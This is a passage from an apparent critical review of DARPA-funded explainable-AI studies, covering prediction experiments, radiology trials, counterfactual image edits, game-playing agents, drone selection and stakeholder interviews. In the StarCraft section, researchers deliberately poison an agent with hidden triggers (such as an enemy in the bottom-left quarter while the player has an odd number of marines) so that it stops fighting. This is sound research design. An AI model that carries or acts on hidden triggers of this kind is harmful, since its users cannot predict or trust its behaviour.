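Rutgers treated explanation as a form of teaching. A good teacher chooses examples from which a particular student is likely to draw the right conclusion. In Bayesian Teaching the conclusion to convey is whatever the AI decided, even if it was wrong. Yang and colleagues set out the rule for choosing an explanation, which in simplified form is:

> P(choose explanation x) ∝ P(learner reaches the AI's decision after seeing x) × P(x)

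The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The system calculates the first term on the right using a learner model, a program that stands in for the user. The second term lets designers favour some explanations in advance, such as smaller sets of examples.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The system trains the learner model separately on small sets of barn and flagpole photographs from the training data, and checks how it labels the barn after each one. If the learner also labels the barn "flagpole" after training on one of the sets, the system shows that set to the user as an explanation. The method depends heavily on the learner model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate one will produce unreliable and confusing explanations.

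The Rutgers researchers and two collaborators tested the idea on everyday photographs in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong et al., 2021). They asked participants which of two labels an AI had given each photograph. The full experiment had 631 participants across 15 conditions. The main comparison was between 66 people who saw examples and saliency maps and 76 who saw no explanation.

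| Share predicted correctly | Examples and saliency maps | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI's decisions | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| Decisions the AI got right | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| Decisions the AI got wrong | 44.0% | 32.5% |

People without explanations tended to assume that the AI would give the same answer they would, so they predicted its correct answers well and its errors badly. Explanations weakened that assumption. This result fits Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and it is one of the better-supported results from the program's teams because many people took part.

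The overall gain depends on the mix of photographs, however. The AI was wrong on two-thirds of them, far more often than would be acceptable in a system in use. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people with explanations would correctly predict about 75% of its decisions, and people without them about 80%. The real rates would probably shift as people got used to a more accurate AI. But the example shows that explanations can help people spot errors and still make them worse at predicting the system overall, because explanations also lead people to doubt correct answers.

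### Radiologists and a collapsed-lung detector

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested the method with seven radiology residents and one medical student. Their AI examines chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Six of the residents worked at the same London hospital group.

For each X-ray, the system drew 10,000 random sets of four examples. Each set contained one case where the AI had correctly found a collapsed lung, one where it had correctly found none, one false positive and one false negative. The learner model, which stood in for the user, was a version of the AI with its final decision rule fitted to only those four cases. The system kept the sets from which this model predicted the AI's verdict on the new X-ray with near certainty. Because the learner model was itself a version of the AI, it may be a poor guide to what a radiologist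 would infer from the same four images.

In the first part of the study, each participant diagnosed eight X-rays. After each diagnosis they looked at the four examples with saliency maps, then at a saliency map of the X-ray itself, and predicted the AI's verdict. On average they predicted six of the eight correctly, with individual scores from five to seven. A statistical model suggested that they were not simply assuming the AI would agree with their own diagnosis. Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped, but nobody made predictions without them, so there is no baseline to compare that average with.

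The saliency maps also make that score difficult to interpret. Each map showed the AI's estimate, pixel by pixel, of the probability of a collapsed lung, and the AI made its diagnosis by applying thresholds to the same estimates. Participants saw the map before predicting the diagnosis, so a large bright area could have revealed the answer. This may also explain Turek's encouraging example of radiologists who were better at predicting such a system's output than at diagnosing the condition. Reading the AI's output from a map can be useful in a clinic, but it requires little understanding of how the AI works.

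The remaining 16 X-rays tested trust. Participants now saw the AI's verdict and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). This test comes closer to measuring appropriate trust, which was DARPA's goal, than a simple trust rating would.

Yet the explanations may not have caused the difference. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis and declined when they didn't, and a competent radiologist will agree with correct diagnoses more often than with wrong ones. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a mistaken AI, they gave agreement as a reason. Some written comments suggest more careful reasoning. One concern was that the AI had been doing badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had been operated on, and so should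 not be certified even when it was right about the image in question.

In the study's one controlled comparison, participants saw the examples and a saliency map for half of these X-rays, and only the map for the other half. The examples made no reliable difference. With eight people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so this is weak evidence that examples are useless to radiologists. But the examples are what distinguish Bayesian Teaching from an ordinary saliency map, and the study found no sign that they improved anyone's judgment of when to trust the AI.

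### Editing a picture to test the answer

SRI International's paper in the special issue, written with colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, is about a system that answers questions about images. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) uses counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would have changed the output. In the paper's example, the system correctly names the sport in a photograph of a tennis match. When a second program replaces the racket with background, the system answers "baseball". A user can infer that the system relies on the racket and gives too little weight to the rest of the image.

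The researchers used attention maps to choose what to remove. These maps mark the parts of an image that matter for answering the question. The researchers made one edit in an area of high attention and another in an area of low attention. If the answer changes when a relevant object disappears and stays the same when an irrelevant one does, the system is behaving sensibly. The edits sometimes left visible traces, so the researchers limited each one to between 10% and 20% of the image.

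They ran two tests with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged 20 image-question pairs. In one test, some participants saw the system's answers to two edited images and others saw only its answer to the original. Both groups then predicted whether a new edit would change the answer. The other test was more realistic and asked participants whether the system would correctly answer the same question about a different, real photograph. It compared five kinds of preparation:

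- no examples;
- two random images with unrelated questions;
- two edits guided by people's attention;
- two edits guided by the AI's attention;
- two real photographs to which the same question had a different answer.

The group with random examples is valuable because people may learn about an AI just by watching it answer more questions. Researchers cannot separate that learning from the effect of carefully chosen examples if they only compare against a group that saw none. Alipour and colleagues report that counterfactual examples improved people's predictions more than random examples did. They also write that real photographs worked best but that generated edits can be "equally effective", which is difficult to reconcile unless the ranking varied between comparisons. If the edits come close, they would be useful because a program can produce many of them, while suitable real photographs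 are hard to find.

The test with edited images is less informative about everyday use because participants in the counterfactual group practised on the same kind of artificial edit they later had to judge. They may have learned how the system reacts to missing objects and smudged backgrounds, which would not help them much with ordinary photographs.

### Comparing results across teams

When researchers assigned people to groups at random, as Oregon State did, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the explanation or procedure caused it for that task and that kind of participant. It is weaker evidence about DARPA's intended users. Most of Oregon State's participants were strategy-game players who had two quiet hours to do a single task. An analyst on shift has other work and may not expect the software to be wrong. The radiologist study tested professionals, but the AI had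 misjudged half of the X-rays used, even though its overall accuracy was about 90%.

None of these studies tested participants again later, so they cannot show whether people remembered what they had learned a week afterwards or still used the explanations after the novelty wore off. That is a serious gap for a program about systems that people would use every day. Oregon State's flat prediction scores are a reason for caution about learning even within one session.

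All three teams used some kind of prediction task, but the tasks differed in what people had to predict and in how much they already knew about the case. The explanations therefore can't be ranked reliably by how well people predicted the AI.

| Experiment | What people predicted | What they had already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Which object the agent would attack | Explanations of earlier moves only |
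| Yang, Vong and colleagues | Which of two labels the AI chose | Examples and a saliency map for that photograph |
| Folke and colleagues | Whether the AI found a collapsed lung | Examples and a map of the AI's own estimates for that X-ray |
| Alipour and colleagues | Whether an answer would change or be correct | Answers to the same question about other images |

Radiologists' six correct predictions out of eight therefore cannot show that Bayesian Teaching works better than reward bars, or even that it works better on X-rays than on everyday photographs.

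The common test problems that the program dropped would have removed some of these differences. Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN all set out to explain answers about images, so they could have shared a set of images, a question-answering system and a control group that saw no explanations, even if no single test could suit every team. The program would then have had at least one direct comparison between different methods.

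## What project teams said went wrong and what they changed

Three of the program's teams wrote broad accounts of their projects, including problems they had not expected. Charles River Analytics worked mainly on agents that play video games, PARC on supply drones, and Raytheon BBN on systems that answer questions about images. These accounts are useful because a journal report of a single experiment rarely describes earlier versions that failed. They are good evidence of what happened in a project but weaker evidence of why, because teams often work out their reasons after seeing the results and do not always test them.

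### A game-playing agent with no strategy

Charles River Analytics' project, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), included researchers from Brown University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The firm's web page *CAMEL* lists the four-year contract at close to $8 million, near the top of the range Gunning had given bidders.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe how the project went in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. The firm's publication list gives the paper only as a June 2021 preprint, so it was probably not part of the special issue.

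The team began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid, scores points the first time they cross each line segment, and loses if they touch one of five enemies. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future score from each possible action. It learned to finish all or most of the first level consistently, and it looked clever because it would head towards an enemy and turn onto a side path at the last moment.

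The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, for example that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there. The researchers tested these statements by changing the situation and watching what the agent did. Its reactions followed no consistent pattern. The researchers spent a long time debugging their explanation software before they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

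They then ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other positions. The score fell sharply every time. In one example from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), they filled in a single line segment at the start of the game. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level as before, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

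Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised good choices for the situations it usually met and had not learned a general rule. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so but doesn't know what the character would do in a different scene. Memorising worked because the agent always started in the same position and the enemies in the team's version of the game followed a fixed timetable.

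Witty and colleagues deliberately chose boards with a segment already filled in, though no normal game of Amidar begins that way. One could call this test unfair, but they argue that an agent that has mastered the game should cope with a small, meaningful change even if it could never have met that board in training. Their argument seems right for DARPA's purposes, because an operator who sends a drone on a mission cannot count on conditions matching the simulator.

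The diagnosis is the best-supported claim in the three accounts, because the researchers tested it by changing one feature of the game at a time. But Druce and colleagues go a little too far when they call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". The actions had no strategic explanation, but "it has memorised what to do and will fail if the board changes" is also an explanation, and probably the one an operator would most need to hear.

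### Explaining when the agent will fail

The team did build an interface to convey that kind of warning. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust*, describe a display that plots two measures as the agent plays:

> estimate error = total gap between the future score the agent expects and the score it actually goes on to earn
>
> distance from training = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖² over all training states s*

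Here, s is the current state of the game and F(s) is the network's internal representation of it, so the second measure shows how unfamiliar the state is as the network represents it. A short text explains the plot. Below it, "what if" panels show how the agent would do if someone added a line segment, filled one in or moved the player. A panel has a green border if the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual score and a red border if it would earn less.

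The display's first measure requires playing the game to the end, so it could not be used to warn anyone in real time. The second measure relies on how the network computes similarity, which may be unreliable if the network has learned the wrong features.

The researchers tested the display on 18 people, some of whom saw only the game. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about trust and acceptance.

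| Average rating | With explanations | Without | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in trust, but according to the results section the difference was not significant. The reported p-value also corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.12. The difference in acceptance is larger but means less than it seems to, because participants rated whether the interface helps people understand how the agent will perform in different conditions, and one group's interface showed little more than a video of the game.

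People who saw the explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform. Druce, Harradon and Tittle acknowledge that users may not have formed a significantly better mental model. This weakens the result on trust, because DARPA's goal was appropriate trust. In another of the firm's studies, 22 people worked with software that detects pedestrians in images. Explanations also increased trust and acceptance there, but did not improve people's predictions.

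### Looking for a better agent

The team also asked whether other learning algorithms would produce agents with more general rules. It compared DQN with PPO, which learns what to do directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and with MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its moves and plans ahead. All three did well in their training environment but poorly when the researchers changed it, even subtly.

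Training on more varied environments helped. CoinRun is a game designed to offer many variants. After training on 10,000 of them, PPO could handle 90% of new variants and DQN 80%. In CartPole, a simpler task in which the agent balances a pole, the researchers varied the starting position far more widely in the tests than in training. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%.

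MuZero ranked second of the three agents over 500 steps, but it was the best at balancing the pole for 50 steps or fewer. The researchers had limited its predictions to 50 steps because longer ones took too much computing time. For the same reason, they could not run it on Amidar, CoinRun or StarCraft. They suggest that an agent that plans is probably easier to explain, and Oregon State switched to planning agents in the same hope. But these tests measured only how robust the agents were, and even if a robust agent has learned a real rule, that rule could be too complicated to explain.

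### Too many true counterfactuals

Even with a consistent agent, the team still had to work out how to explain its behavior. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the person in brighter clothing, but its input is pixels, with no variable for clothing. Drawing conclusions about clothing from direct changes to pixels can be misleading.

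The team therefore trained a separate causal model on variables that people can understand. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, an entry in the program's public toolkit, describes the version for the strategy game StarCraft 2:

1. Software converts the state of the game into readable variables, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen.
2. The causal model learns how these variables relate to the agent's actions, using data from several hundred games.
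3. For a particular action, the model searches for changes to the variables that would have led to a different one.
4. The interface reports a result in words, for instance that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

The model predicted the agent's actions with over 99% accuracy on games it had not seen, but this does not establish that the counterfactuals are correct. If enemies in the top half usually have low health, a model can predict the agent's moves from either position or health, even if only one of them affects what the agent does. Checking a counterfactual requires changing the variable and running the agent again, as the team did with Amidar.

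Accuracy does not determine which counterfactual to show, either. A large change to one variable may alter the agent's decision, and so may small changes to several. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people regard only the gardener's failure as an explanation, because watering the flowers was the gardener's job.

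To make the same choice, a program would need some idea of what is normal or expected. It could rank changes by size, but the smallest change is not necessarily the most relevant. The team found no general solution and left the ranking to future research.

### StarCraft and stubborn mental models

The team chose StarCraft 2 for its main user study because a person and an AI can play it together. The first attempt had limited success. The AI needed both small-scale tactics and overall strategy, and participants with no background in AI had about an hour to learn how it behaved. Druce and colleagues concluded that designers have to consider together the complexity of the agent and its environment and the time the user has available.

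In the team's custom game, the player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies. The player can control both groups or hand one to the AI. Each surviving marine earns 20 points, and a building's health adds up to 100 more, for a maximum of 300 per wave. Handing over a group helps in some waves and hurts in others, so players have a reason to learn the AI's weaknesses.

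The researchers created those weaknesses when they "poisoned" the AI so that, in about a third of the waves, it would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft 2. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its past moves. Their beliefs about the AI were often wrong, and the explanations did not easily change those beliefs. Some people said the AI was terrible and avoided using it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many attributed feelings or plans to the AI, such as a fear of big enemies, when it was following a simple rule like attacking whatever was nearest.

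Some of these reactions were reasonable. An AI that walks into enemy fire in one wave out of three is a poor teammate by the standards of commercial games. Players who stopped using it had noticed a real flaw, but they lacked a more precise idea of when it failed.

Druce and colleagues report that mental models and scores improved after the explanations, with no evidence of significant improvement before them. Players became better at deciding when to use the AI. Some also used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which kept the AI away from the situation that made it fail. This tactic is more persuasive evidence than a trust rating, because a player who uses it must have understood something specific about the AI.

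The size of the benefit is unknown. Druce and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor an effect size, and they refer to a fuller report without identifying it. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a playable version of the system, but its abstract includes no results from users.

Practice may also account for part of the gain, because everyone received the explanations last. Participants had an experimenter-led tutorial, saw contrasting examples of good and bad play, read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant. This coaching might have helped even with weaker explanations. A comparison group given the same coaching without the causal explanations would have separated the effect of the coaching from that of the explanations.

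The planted failures also made the task easier to explain than Amidar had been. A rule about odd numbers of marines can be stated in one sentence, but the Amidar agent had no such rule. The StarCraft study is reasonable evidence that explanations can help people work around a simple, consistent flaw, but much weaker evidence about the irregular failures the team found in an agent it had not tampered with.

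### Choosing between two drones

PARC's project, COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), simulated drones that deliver supplies to military units in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), in the special issue, describes the project. The user must choose the better of two imperfect AI-controlled drones for a mission. The risks depend on the terrain, the flight plan and the mission's goals.

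COGLE divided its explanations into three parts. A "What" explanation compared the drones' actions on the mission in words. A "Why" explanation described the drones' competencies, which the team established through counterfactual experiments. A "Where" explanation marked risks on a map, such as an obstacle the user might have overlooked. The division is sensible because words can describe a drone's trouble avoiding ridges, while a map shows more quickly where a ridge is.

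In the user study, people chose a drone before seeing the explanations. The researchers wanted to see if they would learn to pick the better drone by themselves on later missions. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues attribute this to the problem itself and to when the explanations were given. In flight planning, choices about route, altitude and risk interact to produce a huge number of possibilities, so a lesson from one mission may not apply to the next. The team now thinks explanations would be more useful before the decision, when the user could apply them to the mission at hand.

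The argument about timing is plausible and fits Oregon State's first experiment, where explanations also came after each prediction and accuracy did not improve. But Stefik and colleagues present it as a later reflection, not as an experimental result.

Showing users the comparison of the drones before they choose would also change what a study measures. Users could score well by accepting whichever drone the comparison favours, without understanding why. To test for appropriate trust, researchers would have to include missions where the AI's comparison is wrong and see whether users notice.

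### From displaying explanations to editing them

Raytheon BBN's project, EQUAS (Explainable QUestion Answering System), began with saliency maps, English sentences and lists of features. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021, in the special issue) reports that these static explanations had limited, mostly positive effects. They helped people estimate how competent a system was overall, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right.

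The team then tried many other arrangements, such as having people explain things to the AI or choose among its plans. Four of its experiments illustrate the results.

| Task | Comparison | Result with explanation or human input |
|---|---|---|
| People learn to tell similar birds apart | 71.1% correct with no explanation | 74.3% with saliency maps, 78.8% with counterfactual images |
| People predict whether an AI will answer correctly | 61.4% correct with no explanation | 63.9% with four written rules |
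| An AI follows directions through a building | 60.2% match with the instructed route | 69.0% when a person picks from its five best routes |
| People adjust an AI that has seen one image of an aircraft type | AI without the adjustment | Average gain of 0.006 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall |

The counterfactual images in the bird experiment let learners see which feature separates two species. If the AI labelled a photograph as one species of grebe, the software found a small region that would change the label if swapped with one from a photograph of another species. The gain of nearly eight percentage points is the table's clearest benefit to people, but it shows that an AI's explanations can teach people about birds rather than about the AI.

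The written rules came from a suggestion by Gary Klein, another researcher in the program. After exploring the system's answers, the team wrote that the system was almost always right when the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers, and usually wrong at counting unless the answer was one or two. The team told people to use their judgment for everything else. About 200 people saw the rules with every question and about 200 others did not.

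The rise of 2.5 points is surprisingly small for such specific advice. The rules may not have covered many of the questions, or people may already have guessed that an AI from this period would struggle with text and counting. Either way, the experiment suggests that even a correct, readable summary of a system's strengths may not help much with individual cases.

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that explanations become much more useful when people can interact with them. They think people should be able to edit an explanation and have the system change its behaviour to match. For example, an analyst who sees that an aircraft detector relies on the background could instruct it to use the wing tip instead.

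Their own experiments give this conclusion little support. In the aircraft experiment, online workers picked one of five features for the detector to count as evidence against a match. They made a helpful choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random selection, but their mistakes cancelled most of the benefit. The team then let users paint the important parts of an image, but had not finished that work when the paper appeared.

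The directions experiment went better, with a gain of 8.8 points. Ferguson and colleagues report the improvement as both 9.2% and 13%, but neither figure matches the two scores. The result also depends on a generous definition of explanation. People looked at five possible routes and picked the one that best fitted the instructions, which shows that a person can improve on the AI's choice but not that anyone understood how the AI had ranked the routes.

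An earlier version of the abstract gives a different reason for the change of direction: many other teams in the program were getting better results when users interacted with explanations. The published abstract omits that sentence. If it is accurate, the best evidence for interaction is in other teams' work, such as Berkeley's study of advice to a self-driving car, which also had problems.

Researchers have since pursued the idea with newer tools. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a system in which people finish a task with an AI agent and then question a large language model about the agent. The language model generates answers from records of what the agent observed and did, and from written details of how it works. People can easily ask follow-up questions, but a fluent answer may still misdescribe the agent.

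### Which causes the teams blamed

In Charles River's Amidar and pedestrian studies, PARC's drone study and BBN's test of written rules, explanations did little to help people predict an AI's performance. In Charles River's first StarCraft game and PARC's missions, people also had to learn about more interacting factors than they could absorb. Charles River did better after it simplified the game and coached the players.

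Other lessons are more specific to the task, which fits the managers' view that no universal solution exists. Memorising can be enough for an agent in a game that always begins the same way, but not for a detector that has to recognise new photographs. Flight plans are hard to learn from because the choices in them interact, whereas a bird's markings vary little between photographs.

The teams' reasons for their weak results are plausible, but most of the studies leave room for another cause.

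| Weak result | The team's reason | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar explanations made no sense | The agent had memorised its moves | Faulty explanation software, which the team investigated first |
| StarCraft players avoided the AI | Wrong and stubborn mental models | The AI really was unreliable |
| Drone explanations taught little | Combinatorial missions and late explanations | Unclear explanations or too little practice |
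| Static explanations helped only slightly | No way for users to interact with them | The explanations omitted what users needed |

The Amidar case is the only one in which the team ran experiments that could distinguish between the two causes. In the other cases, the teams attributed the problems to the user, the task or the way the explanation was delivered, and not to their basic method of generating explanations. They may still be right, since a team that has watched dozens of people struggle may well know why. But researchers who have spent four years on a method are likely to look for problems elsewhere first. The Charles River team's long search for a bug is a useful exception.

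Some of the reasons teams gave for what went wrong also lead to proposals for more research. If explanations failed because they came too late or users could not edit them, the obvious next project is to build explanations that come earlier or can be edited. Ferguson and colleagues write that letting people direct an AI through its explanations will be critical for higher levels of autonomy, although none of their experiments tested that claim.

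The teams were nevertheless more candid in their papers than Charles River Analytics later was in its publicity. The company states on its website that an evaluation of CAMEL "supported all major hypotheses" and that the approach increased trust in the pedestrian software. It does not mention there that people became no better at predicting what the software would do.

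## Interviews and reviews on what users need from an explanation

The managers thought no explanation suits everyone, and gave the example of a doctor explaining a diagnosis. A colleague might ask which tests ruled out other diseases, the patient might ask what happens next, and a review board might ask whether the doctor followed accepted practice.

The example suggests that designers should start from users' needs and expect them to vary with role and situation. Teams had reached similar views after failures, such as when Charles River's StarCraft players formed erroneous mental models. But the example is an analogy, not an experimental result. A doctor can see that a patient looks lost and ask what they have understood, while software has to get that information some other way.

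### The Stakeholder Playbook

The program's psychology team later interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, asking what they wanted from explanations. The team turned the answers into a guide for developers called the Stakeholder Playbook (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable AI*). DARPA funded the work.

The participants included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. The researchers found them through professional contacts. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and covered, among other topics, how people had explained AI systems to the participants and whether more knowledge would have helped.

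The researchers expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got, but only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Some said they did not care how a system worked or did not need to know. Hoffman and colleagues, who were psychologists in DARPA's program, list it among the efforts that had assumed all end users and other stakeholders need explanations, an assumption they came to doubt.

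Many participants preferred to find things out for themselves. One, who had experience with predictive models for intelligence analysis, changed one input at a time to see what affected the result, and sometimes checked the answer against a separate analysis. Others asked the developers. Participants asked more often about a system's data than about its inner workings. In its 2017 program update, DARPA had listed six questions a user might ask, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?", none of which was about data.

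Hoffman and colleagues describe the playbook as a list of desires, challenges and cautions. In the published table, "access requirements" take the place of challenges. These are the people, materials or opportunities someone needs in order to understand the system. The playbook covers nine roles or groups of roles, including these five:

| Role | Wants explained | Needs access to | Caution for developers |
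|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professional | Biases, assumptions and limits, in enough depth to explain the system to clients | Trusted engineers and experienced practitioners | None listed |
| Trainer | Many unusual cases, and how to tell when one is approaching | None listed | None listed |
| System evaluator | How inputs relate to outputs, and how to design tests | Developers, when the system does something bizarre | Not all evaluators need the technical details |
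| Policymaker | Weaknesses, shown with unusual cases | None listed | None listed |
| End user | How the system works, why it made a decision, and whether its data are adequate | Developers, and a chance to "poke around" | Some do not care how it works; others want better explanations than they get |

The researchers had also expected people in different roles to need different explanations, but the needs often overlapped. For example, legal and contracting professionals both wanted to know about a system's biases and assumptions. These results are more convincing because the interview procedure favored the answers the researchers had expected. The consent form described AI systems as "black boxes", and the interviewer began by discussing the idea that different stakeholders might need different explanations.

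The exact numbers deserve less trust. Hoffman and colleagues write that eleven participants saw a need, for themselves or others, to examine technical details, but they list only ten. They also attribute one answer to a nineteenth participant. A more serious problem is that many comments were about what other people needed. Four participants described themselves as end users, but none of them had that as their main current role, so the study offers little direct evidence about the people DARPA had in mind.

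Eighteen interviewees are too few to establish how nine roles differ, especially since 16 of them had experience in more than one role. Interviewees also describe what they think would help them, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. Hoffman and colleagues call the playbook a first pass, and it works best as a checklist of questions to ask before designing an explanation.

### What tutoring systems knew about the learner

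Clancey and Hoffman (2021), two members of the psychology team, compared the program with an older field, research on intelligent tutoring systems, which use AI to teach. In their special issue paper, *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they write that this research had already revealed a great deal about explanation and many of its difficulties, and they suggest that explainable AI borrow its methods.

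Both men had helped write *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review for DARPA that gives the history in detail. It begins with expert systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections with if-then rules. Under one rule, an infection in a patient from California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. MYCIN could show a physician that rule, but its model contained nothing about why living there would lead to a fungal infection.

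Researchers then built a tutor called GUIDON on top of MYCIN's rules. It had to work out what a medical student was thinking before it could explain anything useful:

1. The student asks for data about a patient and proposes possible diagnoses.
2. GUIDON works backwards through the rules to find a line of reasoning that would account for the student's behaviour.
3. It estimates which rules the student is overlooking, and distinguishes between not knowing a rule and failing to apply it in this case.
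4. A separate set of rules manages the conversation with the student.

Some tutors did less, and only counted right and wrong answers to decide which exercise came next. Mueller and colleagues describe one of the best results, from a test of SHERLOCK, which taught technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. Apprentices with three years' experience who trained on it outperformed technicians with ten years or more. Users of explainable AI, however, have to learn about the AI itself rather than a separate subject such as circuits.

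Mueller and colleagues attribute the neglect of this work to an "explainability winter" of about two decades, when research on explanation declined along with expert systems. Interest returned with deep learning, but many of the new papers were written for other researchers and tried to expose a network's inner workings. The first expert systems had taken much the same approach, which researchers had judged inadequate by the 1980s.

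This criticism applies only partly to DARPA's program. The Rutgers team did use a learner model to choose its examples, although in the radiology study the model was the same for all eight participants. The technical problem was also harder than in GUIDON, which could compare a student's reasoning with rules that people had written. A neural network has no such rules, so software cannot easily tell where a user's idea of the network is wrong. It would first need a correct description of the network in terms the user understands, and DARPA's teams were still trying to produce one.

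### Testing whether it depends on the user

The advice that a good explanation "depends on the user" is only useful if it helps designers predict which explanation suits whom. Suppose researchers test explanations A and B on doctors and patients, and score how well each person understands the AI. Statisticians call the effect of the user's role on the comparison an interaction:

> interaction = (A's score − B's score, for doctors) − (A's score − B's score, for patients)

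If the interaction between explanation and user group is zero, explanation A's advantage or disadvantage over explanation B is the same for both groups. But even a large interaction may not affect which explanation to choose. If A beats B by 20 points for doctors and by 5 for patients, the interaction is 15 points, but A is still better for both groups. Tailoring explanations to each group helps people understand the AI only if A works better for one group and B for the other.

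The program experiments described earlier do not show this interaction. Oregon State left computer science majors out of its first study, so it could not compare them with other students. Rutgers tested its method on radiologists and on people looking at everyday photographs, but the tasks differed too much to compare the two groups fairly. Another study in the program may have measured the interaction, but the doctor example cannot replace such a measurement.

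Outside the program, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for differences among 149 people recruited online. Participants reviewed comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the words that most affected each decision highlighted. They then answered 12 questions about how the system worked.

Nimmo and colleagues compared participants' answers with their age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted how well people understood the system. Older people tended to score lower, as did people who were more open to new ideas. Age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and they question the value of personalising explanations to such detailed characteristics.

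Everyone in that study saw the same type of explanation, so the results cannot show whether older people would have done better with another type. Most participants also had little experience with AI. The doctor example still holds, because a doctor and a patient differ in medical knowledge and in what they have to decide, and those differences matter more than a difference in personality.

Research on tutoring and games gives some reason to expect that the effect of an explanation depends on the user. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) cites an experiment in which explanations of an AI agent's suggestions helped only people who were less skilled at the game. This fits Turek's lesson that explanations help only when a task is hard enough, since the same task is harder for a beginner. Personality seems to be a less reliable predictor. *Toward XAI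 for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2019) reports a significant effect of agreeableness, but Nimmo and colleagues found no clear link between that trait and understanding.

### Who the explanations failed to help

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Oregon State, came closer to testing for an interaction. It examined which people two sets of explanations had failed to help, and when. Three of the four researchers, Dodge, Anderson and Margaret Burnett, had worked on the university's studies for DARPA, but the US Department of Agriculture and the National Science Foundation helped fund this project.

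*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether redesigning explanations for underserved users would improve them for everyone, which would reduce the need to tailor explanations to each user. In the experiment, 69 participants with no background in AI watched an agent play an expanded version of tic-tac-toe and predicted 17 of its moves over three games. Thirty-four saw the original explanations, and 35 saw a version that the designers had revised using GenderMag, a method for making software suit people who solve problems in different ways.

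Hamid and colleagues measured how wrong each prediction was:

> score of a move = agent's estimated chance of winning − its estimated chance of losing
>
> prediction error = | score of the agent's move − score of the move the participant predicted |

Suppose the agent's move scores 40. Predicting a move that scores 38 gives an error of 2, and predicting one that scores −50 gives an error of 90. Ordinary marking would count both as wrong. It showed a difference between the two versions on only one of the 17 predictions, while measuring the size of the error showed visible differences on six.

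Participants' comments suggested that a new feature was the cause. The revised version listed the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn, and over a third of the people who saw the list said it was useful. It helped on three of the six predictions, when the game was continuing in the same direction. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date, but people still tended to choose from it, which made their predictions worse. A designer could have anticipated these situations.

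The researchers also divided participants by problem-solving style. People in one group had at least three of five traits, including caution about technology, low confidence and a preference for gathering information thoroughly. The revised explanations hurt both groups on one move and helped both on another. On a third, they helped one group and hurt the other, a pattern that would justify giving different people different explanations.

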